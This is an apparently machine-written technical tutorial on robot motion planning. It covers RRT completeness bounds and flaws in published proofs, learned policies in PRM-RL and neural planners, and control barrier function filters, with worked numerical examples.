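Pr[failure] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{k−i} ≤ (m / (m−1)!) · kᵐ · e^{−pk}.

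Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of k, and the last step requires p below ½ and k much larger than m. Since p and m do not depend on k, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than kᵐ grows, so the bound tends to zero as k increases.

### How many samples that takes

For a path of length 1 in the unit square with ν = 0.1, we get m = 50, balls of radius 0.02, and p = π · 0.02² ≈ 0.00126. The tree advances by one ball about every 800 samples, and all 50 successes take m/p ≈ 40,000 samples on average. By the binomial sum, the probability of failure falls to 1% after about 54,000 samples. The simpler formula on the right gives a much weaker bound, which exceeds 1 until k reaches about 400,000.

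In six dimensions, the same calculation gives p ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and an average of 1.5 × 10¹¹ samples. At a million samples per second, that would take 42 hours.

The bound depends on which route to the goal is used to calculate it. Suppose the two round obstacles from the potential-field example are in a room of 8 by 8 metres, the robot starts at (−3, 0), the goal is at (3, 0), and the goal radius and step length are both half a metre. The straight path through the gap has a clearance of 0.2 metres, which gives a bound of about 1.9 million samples on average. A detour through (0, 2.2) is longer but stays more than half a metre from everything, which lowers the bound to about 150,000. The theorem holds for any path with clearance, so the smaller bound applies.

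These upper bounds are very loose. The proof does not count a sample that lands two balls ahead, or a tree that reaches the goal by another route. Most importantly, it leaves out samples that land far away. In open space with η = 0.1, each of these samples adds a step of 0.1 to the tree, whereas the process in the proof advances by 0.02 every 800 samples.

The bound greatly overestimates the number of samples needed in practice. For *NeurRAFT*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to plan for a seven-joint arm. One of their training sets contains 6.54 million paths computed by AIT*, a more refined sampling-based planner. In seven dimensions, with the path length and ν from above, the bounding process needs about 8 × 10¹² samples per path. At a million samples per second, it would have taken 1.7 million years to compute the whole set.

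The same work shows that the theorem helps little once a planner has to meet a deadline. AIT* solved 78% of 1,800 problems that a second planner had solved, although it had the exact geometry of each scene. It probably ran out of time on the rest. The neural planner, which was trained on AIT*'s paths and has no completeness theorem, solved 98% of the same problems from a point cloud, a set of measured surface points. An engineer who needs a path soon can learn more from a success rate on similar problems than from the proof.

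### Robots that cannot move in a straight line

A car cannot move sideways, and an arm that is already swinging cannot reverse at once. For such robots, line 5 would require a steering function, a routine that computes a motion from one state to another. Computing that motion is itself a hard problem for many robots. LaValle and Kuffner's tree can grow without a steering function. The planner draws a random action u and a random duration t of at most T_prop, then simulates applying u from x_near for that long. The robot's final state is the new point.

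For this version, Kleinbort and colleagues assume that the equation of motion x' = f(x, u) is Lipschitz continuous, which means that small changes in state or action change the motion only in proportion:

|f(x₀, u) − f(x₁, u)| ≤ K_x |x₀ − x₁| and |f(x, u₀) − f(x, u₁)| ≤ K_u |u₀ − u₁|.

The braking car from the introduction satisfies both conditions with K_x = K_u = 1. A gripper that strikes a table does not, because its velocity jumps, so the theorem covers motion through free space but not pushing or grasping. Kleinbort and colleagues also assume that some sequence of constant actions, each held for a while, produces a trajectory that reaches the goal with positive clearance. Under these assumptions, the probability of failure again falls exponentially with k.

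Their original proof of this contained an error. It again used a chain of equal balls, now of radius δ, and needed to show that a robot starting anywhere in one ball has some chance of landing in the inner two fifths of the next. That required a duration τ with

2δ/5 − ε − e^{K_x τ} δ > 0

for a small positive ε, and the proof claimed that any sufficiently small τ would do. But the exponential is never below 1, so the left-hand side is always less than −3δ/5. Intuitively, if two robots start a distance δ apart and perform the same action, nothing in the assumptions brings them closer together.

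*Corrections to "Probabilistic Completeness of RRT for Geometric and Kinodynamic Planning"* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2023) repaired the proof with balls of increasing radius and kept the theorem. It left the lemma about the nearest point of the tree unchanged, so it seems that each ball must be more than 2.5 times as wide as the one before. After 50 steps, the last ball would be almost 10²⁰ times as wide as the first, and the first balls would be so small that hitting them by chance would take impractically long. The theorem still establishes that the planner eventually succeeds, but this version cannot help anyone choose k.

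Small changes to the algorithm can destroy even that guarantee. In 2014, Kunz and Stilman studied a variant from the original RRT paper that applies each action for a fixed duration and picks the action that brings the robot closest to the sample, rather than a random one. The tree then heads for the sample more directly, but they constructed a robot for which this variant has a success rate of zero. As Kleinbort and colleagues explain, the tree can reach only some of the states that the robot can reach. Some sequences of actions never come up, however long the planner runs. Kleinbort and colleagues left open whether the guarantee holds for several other combinations, such as a random duration with the best action. An engineer who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has to check which variant the software implements.

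Caron and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in planners that do use a steering function. They tested a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it without first swinging it back and forth. A simple RRT quickly found a solution with a steering function whose accelerations converge as the two states it connects get closer, but it found none with standard Bézier curves, which lack this property. Caron and colleagues also criticise earlier completeness proofs for robots with dynamics, because checking the proofs' assumptions is at least as hard as solving the planning problem.

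### Shorter paths

The first path an RRT finds is often jagged and roundabout, and more sampling does not necessarily fix it. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2010) proved that under mild conditions the cost of the best path in the tree almost surely converges to a value above the optimum. This happens because the tree never revises an edge.

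When Karaman and Frazzoli's variant, RRT*, adds a point, it looks at all tree points within a certain radius and connects the new point through whichever gives the best route from the start. It then reroutes the others through the new point where that improves their routes. Karaman and Frazzoli showed that path quality then converges to the optimum, a property called asymptotic optimality.

Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019) found a gap in this proof as well. Their new proof, in *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT\**, requires a larger radius. With n points in d dimensions, the radius should shrink in proportion to (log n / n)^{1/(d+1)} instead of (log n / n)^{1/d}, because the order in which the samples arrive acts like one more dimension. For 10,000 points in the plane, ignoring constant factors, the radius roughly triples and each new point has about ten times as many neighbours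 to check.

*Refined Analysis of Asymptotically-Optimal Kinodynamic Planning in the State-Cost Space* (Kleinbort, Granados and colleagues, 2019) analyses a planner for robots without a steering function. The planner treats the cost so far as an extra coordinate and grows an ordinary RRT in the enlarged space. The paper shows that, for any given trajectory with clearance, the probability that the planner's result exceeds that trajectory's cost by more than a chosen percentage falls exponentially. One of the paper's lemmas comes from the flawed 2018 proof, so this result probably needs the same repair.

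Finding the shortest path can conflict with keeping a robot safe, because the shortest path around a box touches its corners. When RRT* minimizes path length, the path tends to move closer to obstacles the longer the planner runs, unless engineers enlarge the obstacles or add a penalty for passing near them.

### When there is no path

If someone has closed the drawer that the gripper needs to reach into, an RRT uses all its iterations and returns a tree with no point in the goal region. It also does this when a path exists but its random samples failed to find it. The robot safely stays where it is, but the operator can't tell whether to run the planner longer or open the drawer.

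The failure bound gives a partial answer when applied to a search that has already failed. Suppose a planner with a step length and goal radius of at least 0.1 has drawn 54,000 samples in the unit square without finding a path. Then either no path of length 1 or less has a clearance of 0.1, or an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred.

A roadmap with regularly spaced points does not depend on chance. If we divide the unit square into 36 × 36 cells and use their centres as points, every ball of radius 0.02 centred in the square contains at least one point. By the lemma's argument, if a path with a clearance of 0.1 exists, each ball along it contains a roadmap point, and the segments between consecutive points are short and free. So if the roadmap joins every pair of points that are up to 0.06 apart and have a free segment between them, and still does not connect the start to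 the goal, no path of any length with that clearance exists. This takes 1,296 points instead of 40,000 random samples, but the number still grows with dimension, reaching 57 billion in six dimensions.

Neither method rules out a tighter path, such as one with a clearance of 0.05. This often hardly matters, because a robot with imprecise sensors should not take such a path anyway. Proving that no path exists requires finding a barrier, which is a closed surface in configuration space that consists entirely of configurations in collision and separates the start from the goal. A computer can assemble one from small cells. A cell is completely blocked if the depth of its centre inside an obstacle exceeds the distance from the centre to the cell's corners. Once blocked cells form an unbroken wall around the start, with the goal outside, the robot can report that the task is impossible. A search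 for a path and a search for a barrier can run at the same time. One of them will finish, except in borderline cases where obstacles only just touch, but for an arm with many joints both may take too long to be useful.

*Resolution completeness*, a section of LaValle's textbook, describes a deterministic alternative for robots with dynamics. The planner works through a series of models with ever shorter time steps and finer choices of action. Each model may have infinitely many reachable states, so the planner alternates between searching deeper in one model and moving on to the next, so that it eventually visits every state of every model. Its guarantee therefore doesn't depend on randomness, but the search still runs forever if no solution exists.

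### What keeps the planned path clear of obstacles

Completeness is a liveness property. The planner avoids collisions only through the check in line 6, which the theorem assumes is correct.

Software usually checks each segment by testing closely spaced configurations along it. A point robot that tests every 2 centimetres can therefore plan a path through a plate 1 centimetre thick. Requiring a minimum clearance at each tested point prevents this. Every point of the segment is within 1 centimetre of a tested one, so if each tested point is more than 1 centimetre from the nearest obstacle, the whole segment is free. For an arm, the calculation has to allow for its reach, because turning the shoulder joint by 0.02 radians moves a gripper 80 centimetres away by 1.6 centimetres.

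The clearance in the theorem applies only to the path assumed to exist, so the path the planner returns may pass much closer to an obstacle. If the robot needs a 5-centimetre margin, engineers have to enlarge the obstacles by that amount before planning. The theorem then guarantees success only where a path remains through the narrowed gaps.

Even a correct check does not protect the robot if the map is wrong. Tian and colleagues note that sampling-based planners need an explicit geometric model of the scene, which is hard to reconstruct accurately from sensor data. If one box hides another from the cameras, line 6 treats the hidden box as free space. On more than 500 problems with a real arm and three depth cameras, their neural planner succeeded in about 86%, roughly ten percentage points less than in simulation. They attribute the drop to noisy and partly hidden surfaces and to unfamiliar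 obstacle shapes.

Their system also handles failure differently from an RRT. It generates several candidate paths and discards those that collide with a mesh reconstructed from the cameras. If all of them collide, it selects the one that penetrates the obstacles least. An RRT in the same situation returns no path. This is better for an outer layer, provided that the surrounding software keeps the robot still when there is no path.

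Finally, the obstacles must stay still. The proof places its balls in a free space that does not change while the tree grows, and the path is valid only while that space remains free. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers more than four metres during a three-second arm motion. The robot can plan again whenever something moves, but no new search is guaranteed to find a path within a fixed time, and the arm may meanwhile be moving too fast to stop. A learned policy executing the motion will also drift from the planned path, and the robot is sure to avoid the obstacles only while that drift stays smaller than the path's actual clearance.

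## A roadmap planner that directs a learned policy

A planned path specifies only geometry, and a learned policy that follows it will drift. PRM-RL, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, addresses this by testing the policy on every stretch of the roadmap before the planner may use that stretch. Robots using this method crossed office buildings, but small failure rates add up on a long route, and the planner's completeness theorem no longer applies.

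### Testing every edge

In *PRM-RL*, Faust, Ramirez and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that drives a wheeled robot to a nearby goal. The policy receives the goal's position and 64 distance readings from a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres, and it sets the speeds of the two wheels. It can handle sensor noise and small obstacles, but the robot gets stuck behind wide walls and in dead ends, much like one steered by a potential field, because the scanner covers only its immediate surroundings.

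To prepare for a new building, the software scatters random points over the floor plan. For each pair of points up to 10 metres apart, it then runs a test in simulation:

1. Place the robot at the first point.
2. Let the policy drive towards the second point, with noise added to the sensor readings.
3. Count a success if the robot comes within half a metre of the second point, without a collision and within a time limit.
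4. Repeat this 20 times and add an edge to the roadmap if the success rate reaches 85%.

On a long trip, the planner gives the robot the waypoints of the shortest route one at a time, switching to the next when the robot is close enough to the current one. Because the policy can steer around corners, an edge may connect two points even if an obstacle blocks the straight line between them. The roadmap leaves out any edge that the policy often fails to travel, even if the way is clear.

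Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, explain why such trials reveal risks that nearby sensor readings do not. Suppose noise shifts the robot sideways at every step, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, while the policy keeps 30 centimetres from any wall. By their formula, the robot has an 87% chance of completing 100 steps beside one wall without touching it. In a corridor with walls on both sides, the chance is 76%, although the nearest wall is no closer. The simulated trials cover the whole stretch, so they include this accumulated risk.

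### How far the robots got

In the 2017 simulations, the longest successful indoor trip covered about 215 metres and passed 45 waypoints. Over 100 random trips on each of four maps, PRM-RL completed between 38% and 56%, compared with 8% to 28% for a roadmap of straight lines. A second policy flew a drone with a hanging load for more than 1,000 metres through a simulated city and kept the load within 45 degrees of vertical. In much smaller physical tests, the wheeled robot completed five runs through a slalom of four obstacles in a space of 8 by 3 metres, and the drone flew in a space of 3 by 4 metres.

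Francis and colleagues used a better policy, which had to get within 25 centimetres of each waypoint, and stricter tests. They required success in at least 90% of the 20 trials for a sparse roadmap and in all 20 for a dense one. They compared several methods on simulated trips of up to 100 metres in three buildings. With the sparse roadmaps, the success rates were:

| Route | Driver | Trips completed |
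|---|---|---|
| None | Learned policy | 8.5% |
| Straight-line roadmap | Straight-line driving | 12.4% |
| Straight-line roadmap | Potential field | 29.2% |
| Straight-line roadmap | Dynamic window approach | 40.5% |
| Roadmap tested with the policy | Learned policy | 86.5% |

The dynamic window approach, a classical method, simulates a few possible speeds and turning rates and picks the best. It kept the robot farthest from obstacles, but the robot often drove in loops, and its paths were about seven times as long as necessary. With the dense roadmap, PRM-RL reached 91.7%.

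The comparison doesn't include the learned policy following a straight-line roadmap, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from testing the edges and how much from using a good policy on any roadmap. Success rose as Francis and colleagues made the threshold stricter, which is some separate evidence that the tests matter. The roadmap also took less computation to build with a stricter threshold, since the software could drop a candidate edge at its first failure.

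On real robots, the method completed 23 of 27 trips at one site. At a second site, it completed 3 of 8 with a sparse roadmap and 11 of 13 with a dense one, including a 221-metre trip. In a mock living room, it completed 86% of 64 trips with the sparse roadmap and 92% with the dense one. Near-collisions count as failures in these figures because an emergency stop ended the run.

### Twenty edges in a row

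If each edge succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a route of n edges succeeds with probability pⁿ. A twenty-edge route succeeds 36% of the time when each edge is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time when each edge is 99% reliable. For the same route to succeed 95% of the time, each edge must be about 99.7% reliable.

Faust and colleagues multiplied the measured success rates of the edges along each planned route and expected 90% to 95% of trips to succeed, but 38% to 56% did. In one building, where routes averaged 12.6 waypoints, the expected success rate of 92% corresponds to about 99.3% per edge, and the actual rate of 56% to about 95.5%. A shortfall of about four percentage points per edge is therefore enough to explain the whole gap.

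Part of the shortfall came from failures caused by the robot's inertia. On a real route, unlike in testing, the robot is still moving when its goal switches to the next waypoint. The drone's policy stopped at every waypoint and had no such failures.

Luck probably contributed too, because 20 trials are too few to measure an edge's reliability precisely. An edge with a true reliability of 80% succeeds in at least 17 of 20 trials 41% of the time, in at least 18 trials 21% of the time, and in all 20 only 1% of the time, which favours the strictest threshold. But an edge with a reliability of 95% still passes all 20 trials 36% of the time, so a perfect score does not distinguish 95% from 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that an edge is at least 99% reliable takes about 300 trials without a failure. One of the large roadmaps had 1.4 million candidate edges, so testing all of them this thoroughly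 would take about 420 million trials.

Francis and colleagues estimated each edge's reliability more cautiously, as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. This gives 95.5% when every trial succeeds. Multiplying that reliability over a route with about ten waypoints predicts 62% success, well below the 91.7% they measured for the dense roadmap. Multiplying edge reliabilities has therefore overestimated success in one study and underestimated it in the other.

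Edges may also fail together. At one site, curtains behind a glass wall shifted the robot's position estimate by half a metre, and it drove dangerously close to a wall for long distances. If failures are concentrated in a few bad runs like this, more runs succeed from start to finish than the formula predicts, but a robot that tries again under the same conditions will probably fail again.

A planner can also consider reliability when it chooses a route. It replaces each edge's length in metres with −log p, where p is the edge's estimated success probability. The lengths along a route then add up to −log of the route's success probability, so an ordinary shortest-path search finds the most reliable route. When every edge has a perfect score, the estimates are all equal and the search picks the route with the fewest edges.

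### Replanning after a failure

Neither version of PRM-RL replans. If the robot has not reached a waypoint when its time runs out, the trip counts as a failure. A robot that is merely stuck could instead plan a new route from its current position, but Francis and colleagues leave this to future work.

Replanning can greatly increase the share of trips the robot completes. Suppose that on each edge the policy succeeds with probability 95%, gets stuck with probability 4% and collides with probability 1%. Without replanning, the robot completes 36% of 20-edge trips. If it can try again whenever it gets stuck, each edge eventually succeeds with probability 0.95/0.96, or about 99%, and the robot completes 81% of trips. But the share of trips that end in a collision also rises, from 13% to 19%, because the robot drives further. Replanning does not make the driving itself safer, so a separate layer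 has to prevent collisions.

The calculation assumes that a new attempt has the same chance as the first. That assumption fails if someone has closed a door, and the robot then has to remove the edge through that door from the roadmap and look for a way around. PRM-RL doesn't change its roadmap after constructing it, so the policy alone has to deal with anything that moves. With 40 simulated pedestrians in the building, the success rate fell to 53%.

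### Completeness with a network in the loop

The proof for sampling-based planners assumes that the planner can always connect two nearby points in open space. Straight-line connections satisfy this assumption, but a learned policy may not. Francis and colleagues found that PRM-RL's success rate levelled off at about one point per square metre, where the policy rather than the number of samples became the limit. If the policy usually fails at a certain doorway, more samples will not produce a reliable edge through it. They can even do harm, because each new pair of points on either side of the doorway raises the chance that an unreliable edge passes its 20 trials by luck.

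A network can also do the planning itself. Qureshi, Simeonov and colleagues (2018), in *Motion Planning Networks*, trained one network to compress a point cloud of the obstacles into a short code, and a second to propose the robot's next configuration from that code, the current configuration and the goal. The training examples were paths computed by RRT*. They note that neural networks offer no theoretical guarantees on their performance, so they added a classical planner as a backup. Qureshi, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Planning Networks*, the longer journal version of the 2018 paper, claim that the combination inherits RRT*'s probabilistic completeness. It works as follows:

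1. The network extends a path alternately from the start and from the goal until a straight segment can join the two parts.
2. A collision checker tests every segment.
3. Where a segment is blocked, the network tries again between its two end points, a fixed number of times. Randomly switching off some of its units makes each attempt different.
4. RRT* takes over any segments that are still blocked.
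5. The collision checker tests the complete path before the robot receives it.

On four sets of simulated problems, the network alone solved at least 94%, and the network combined with RRT* solved all of them. For a seven-joint arm, the network alone solved 88% in 0.6 seconds on average. Without the new attempts in step 3, it succeeded only 60% to 70% of the time. Many of its first paths would therefore have hit an obstacle, so the guarantee depends on checking every path.

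The theorem assumes that the two end points given to RRT* lie in free space and that a collision-free path connects them. The original start and goal meet both assumptions whenever the problem is solvable. But in step 4, RRT* receives intermediate points chosen by the network, and the collision checker only confirms that these points are free, not that the robot can reach them. If the network places a point in a locked room, RRT* will search forever for a way in, even when the corridor from the start to the goal is open. The guarantee therefore depends on the network. An engineer can fix this by running an ordinary RRT from the original start to the original goal in parallel. As long as that search keeps drawing samples from the whole space, its theorem applies, however bad the network's suggestions are.

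In a second variant, the network only supplies samples. RRT* uses them for a fixed number of iterations and then returns to uniform random sampling. The proof from the previous section still applies. In it, a chain of balls leads to the goal, and the tree advances whenever a sample lands in the next ball. Extra points from the network cannot block an advance, so the failure bound holds once uniform sampling begins. If the planner instead draws 5% of its samples uniformly throughout, the bound still holds but requires 20 times as many samples. With no uniform samples, the probability of hitting some ball may be zero. For example, a network that has learned to drive through gaps might never suggest the detour around a blocked one.

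In *Constrained Motion Planning Networks X*, Qureshi, Dong and colleagues (2020) claim to retain the classical planner's guarantees for tasks with strict constraints too, such as carrying a full glass upright. The permitted configurations for these tasks form a thin surface in configuration space, and uniform samples have zero probability of landing on it. The planner has to move each sample onto the surface, so the guarantee depends on whether the moved samples can reach every part of it.

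### When the network drives

These arguments do not apply to a policy that moves the robot. A planner can make millions of failed attempts because checking a blocked segment takes only a little computing time. When a robot is moving, a failed attempt may be a collision. If every attempt carries some fixed risk of collision, more attempts make a collision more likely.

The collision check also fails to show that the robot's path is clear, because it tests the straight segments between waypoints while the policy follows some other curve. PRM-RL addresses this by running the policy itself in the test, but that only measures a success rate in a simulator. Francis and colleagues state that even a high threshold for that rate does not guarantee collision-free trips.

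### Enlarging the obstacles by the tracking error

FaSTrack, a framework from 2017, bounds how far a robot can drift from its planned path. A fast planner with a very simple model of motion moves an imaginary point through the map, and a tracking controller makes the real robot follow it. Before deployment, a computer finds the worst case by solving a two-player game. One player moves the point and chooses disturbances such as wind to increase the distance between the point and the robot, and the other controls the robot to limit that distance. The solution provides the tracking controller and a distance E, and a robot using that controller always stays within E of the point. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by E and plans in the space that remains.

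E can be worked out by hand for motion along a line. Suppose the point moves at a speed of up to w and can reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate or brake at up to b. If the robot is at the point when the point reverses at full speed, it needs 2w/b seconds to match the new velocity, and the two separate by 2w²/b in that time. A better controller lets the robot trail the moving point by w²/b, so that when the point reverses, the robot overshoots by no more than w²/b on the other side. No controller can do better, so E = w²/b.

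With w = 0.5 m/s and b = 1 m/s², E is 25 centimetres. Suppose the same bound holds in every direction for the robot that stalled in front of a 40-centimetre gap. Enlarging both obstacles by 25 centimetres closes the gap, so the planner has to go around. At 0.4 m/s, E falls to 16 centimetres and a passage 8 centimetres wide remains, so a slower robot can safely use narrower gaps.

This restores both guarantees, provided the map is correct, the brakes deliver b, and the disturbances stay within the assumed limits. RRT's completeness theorem applies to the space between the enlarged obstacles, and the robot can follow any path found there to within E of the goal without a collision.

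Such a bound is hard to obtain for a neural policy. Each bound applies only to the controller it was calculated for. In the example, a controller that stays exactly on the point needs 50 centimetres instead of 25. For a network, the calculation would have to cover every sensor reading that can occur, and no equations describe what a camera will show. A policy like PRM-RL's also chooses its own way around obstacles between waypoints up to 10 metres apart, so it may be metres from the straight line without having made a mistake. Enlarging the obstacles by that much would block most corridors.

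Engineers can measure the drift instead. If they record the largest deviation in each of 99 runs, the next run under the same conditions has at most a 1% chance of deviating more than any of them did. This bound no longer applies if the policy or the surroundings change.

### Neural planners for robot arms

The problem is easier when the network only plans and a conventional controller executes the path, because engineers can compute a tracking bound for that controller. Many neural planners for arms work this way. In *Neural MP*, Dalal, Khaky and colleagues (2024) trained a network on paths through a million simulated scenes. The network proposes small changes in the joint angles, and an ordinary joint controller carries them out. On 64 tasks with a real arm, they report success rates 23% higher than a sampling-based planner's, 17% higher than an optimisation-based planner's and 79% higher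 than an earlier neural planner's.

To reduce collisions, the planner generates 100 paths and counts the measured obstacle points that would be too close to the arm along each one. It picks the path with the lowest count. This calculation assumes that the obstacles stay still and that the controller reaches every waypoint with no tracking error. The paper adds that the distance check can be imprecise in tight spaces. Enlarging the arm's outline by a known tracking error would remove the second assumption, but it would also rule out some of the tight spaces where the paper reports that the planner does well.

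Soleymanzadeh and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that ensuring the safety of these networks analytically is still challenging, and that they often struggle with unfamiliar scenes. The survey lists planning time, path cost and the share of successfully planned paths as the common measures of performance. These do not measure whether the arm hit something while carrying out the plan.

The selection rule in Neural MP has no cutoff, so it returns a path even if all 100 candidates collide. The 2026 planner by Tian and colleagues, described in the previous section, also falls back on the path that penetrates the obstacles least. Motion Planning Networks would pass such a case to RRT* and return no path if RRT* also failed.

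## A barrier filter between the policy and the motors

A barrier filter checks each command before it reaches the motors, whereas a planner only chooses the route. If the policy proposes an action that would move the robot towards an obstacle too quickly, the filter replaces it with the closest action that would not. This correction has a simple formula. A short proof shows that the robot then never collides, but real motors, computers and sensors do not fully meet the proof's assumptions. The potential field trapped the robot in front of the 40-centimetre gap. With the filter, the robot gets through, but the filter can still hold it at the surface of an obstacle forever.

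### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Let h(x) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states, zero on the border and negative beyond it, such as the distance to a wall. The barrier condition is

h' ≥ −αh,

where α, the barrier gain, is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the wall, the margin may shrink quickly. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot half a metre from the wall may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s.

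For a robot that moves according to x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule gives h' = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, so the action u determines how fast the margin changes. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if some action satisfies the condition in every safe state. Singletary and colleagues' definition also requires ∇h ≠ 0 on the border, and it allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of αh.

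To see that the safe set is forward invariant, multiply h by e^{αt} and differentiate:

d/dt (e^{αt} h) = e^{αt} (h' + αh) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−αt}, and a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. If the robot starts outside the safe set, perhaps because someone put a box too close to it, h is negative, and the condition forces h to rise until the robot is back in the set. The proof also assumes that the filtered action is Lipschitz continuous in the state, so that the equation of motion has exactly one solution.

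For the braking car from the introduction, h = d − v²/(2b) and h' = −v − vu/b. Solving the barrier condition for the acceleration gives

u ≤ −b + αbh/v.

At 20 m/s, 35 metres from the wall and with b = 8 m/s², the margin h is 10 metres. With α = 1, the filter brakes at 4 m/s² or more, even if the policy commands acceleration. It reaches full braking at h = 0 and never needs more than that.

### The smallest correction

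The filter looks for the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. To solve it by hand, let the vector a collect the coefficients of u in the constraint, and move everything else to the right-hand side. The constraint becomes a·u ≥ c, with c = −αh − ∇h·f(x). The actions that satisfy it lie on one side of a plane. If the nominal action is on that side, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the closest valid action is the foot of the perpendicular from u_nom to the plane, so it has the form u_nom + s·a for some number s. Substituting this into a·u = c gives s, and the two cases combine into

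u = u_nom + max(0, c − a·u_nom) · a / |a|².

Suppose a wall is half a metre ahead, α is 1, and the policy commands 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

When there are several obstacles, each adds a constraint, and a numerical solver finds the closest action that satisfies them all. Singletary and colleagues instead applied the formula only to the nearest obstacle, which is faster to compute but can fail in a corner. Suppose two discs of radius 0.5 overlap, with centres at (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4). A robot at the corner between them, at (−0.3, 0), has a desired velocity of 3.3 m/s to the right. The correction for each disc sends the robot towards the other, so the nearest disc keeps alternating and the robot zigzags into the corner at an average of 2.1 m/s. If the solver enforces both constraints,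 the robot stops.

### Through the gap of 40 centimetres

In the potential-field example, two discs of radius 0.5 had their centres at (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.7), and the goal was at (3, 0). Let the desired velocity be the goal minus the position, which is the same pull as before, and set the barrier gain to 1. On the x-axis, the sideways parts of the two corrections cancel. When the robot is a distance s in front of the narrowest point and D from each centre, the two constraints limit its speed to

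D(D − 0.5)/s, where D² = s² + 0.49.

Three metres before the gap, the filter cuts the speed from the desired 6 m/s to 2.65 m/s. The limit is lowest at s = 0.44, at about 0.61 m/s instead of the desired 3.44 m/s. It then rises, and the robot drives through. A small sideways displacement shrinks as the robot approaches, because the constraint from the closer disc is tighter and steers the robot back towards the middle.

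The potential field stopped the same robot more than half a metre from either disc. The filter can bring it to rest only at the surface of an obstacle, where h = 0. When the robot is at rest, h' is zero, and if the filter is holding it there, the barrier condition holds with equality, so 0 = −αh and h must be zero. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) uses this as a step in a general proof about where such controllers can stall.

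The robot's progress still depends on tuning. At a gain of 1, the filter slows the robot long before there is any danger. The robot's lowest speed in the gap is proportional to the gain, and at a gain of about 6 the filter would not slow it at that point at all.

### A repulsive potential as a barrier

Engineers who already have a repulsive potential can turn it into a barrier function. Singletary and colleagues define

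h(x) = 1/(1 + U_rep(x)) − δ,

where δ is a small positive number. Far from the obstacle, U_rep is zero and h is almost 1. Near the surface, U_rep grows without limit and h falls to −δ. To prove that h is a CBF for a robot that can take on any velocity at once, they first compute the gradient:

∇h = −∇U_rep / (1 + U_rep)².

On the border h = 0, the potential equals 1/δ − 1. If δ is small enough, this value is so high that the border lies within the obstacle's range, where ∇U_rep is not zero. So ∇h is not zero there either. The robot can choose its velocity freely, so wherever ∇h is not zero it can give h' any value, including one that satisfies the barrier condition. Outside the obstacle's range, ∇h is zero, so h' = 0, which satisfies the condition because h is positive there.

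With K_rep = ρ₀ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the border is 2.2 centimetres from the obstacle's surface. The filter takes the attractive force as its nominal velocity and uses the repulsive potential only to limit that velocity. In Singletary and colleagues' simulation, the robot oscillated less than with the original potential field and returned more quickly to its direct route after passing an obstacle.

Li and Sun go further and derive the potential-field controller from a filter. Their filter has a stricter condition, which makes the robot back away from any obstacle within range. As printed, the condition reproduces the sum of the attractive and repulsive forces only where they are at right angles. It still shows that the potential field does not let the robot approach an obstacle slowly.

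Singletary and colleagues flew a drone in five tests. It got through a 0.7-metre doorway with a barrier filter but not with a potential field. In the other four tests, it flew between two offset obstacles, around a single obstacle and through a wider doorway, and headed for a goal behind a large wall. The filter used an untuned gain of 1 and kept the drone's centre at least 0.3 metres from every point its laser scanner measured, which left a corridor 10 centimetres wide in the narrow doorway. The potential field produced many more oscillations on the real drone than in simulation, while the filter behaved much the same in both. In a separate flight, a pilot deliberately steered towards the obstacles, and the filter prevented a crash.

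The tests are few, and the proof does not cover them. It assumes the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly, but the drone's flight controller followed the filtered velocity with some lag. Singletary and colleagues leave a guarantee for that setup to future work.

### Where the filter holds the robot

In the fifth test, the drone stopped in front of the wall, which was correct because the drone had no way past. But a filter would also stop it if the wall had an open end a few metres to the side.

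Suppose a long wall runs along the y-axis, the robot is to its left, and the goal is 3 metres beyond the wall at (3, 0). The desired velocity is again the goal minus the position, and the gain is 1. If the robot is a distance d from the wall and at height y, the filter limits its speed towards the wall to d and leaves its sideways velocity at −y. Both d and y therefore shrink like e^{−t}. A robot that starts at d = 2 and y = 4 is about 3 centimetres from (0, 0), the wall point nearest the goal, after five seconds. If someone pushes it along the wall, it slides back to that point.

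With the same pull, a round obstacle causes no such trap. As with the potential field, the only stall point is directly opposite the goal and is unstable. But an unequal pull can turn this point into a trap, as Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed. Their goal is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The pull comes from the function

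V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²),

which has its only minimum at the goal. V is a control Lyapunov function, meaning that some action can always decrease it. The robot's pull is along −∇V = (−6x₁, −x₂), so it corrects a sideways error much faster than it descends. A gripper that first centres itself above an object and then moves down behaves similarly.

At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), the pull points straight down into the obstacle, and the filter cancels it. If the robot is moved 1 centimetre to the right along the surface, the sideways pull back to the middle is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The surface slopes away slightly there, so part of the downward pull of 4.5 acts along it and pushes the robot further right with strength 4.5 × 0.01/1.5 = 0.03. The pull back to the middle is stronger, so the robot returns to the stall point. If both weights are 1, the sideways pull is only 0.01, and the robot slides off.

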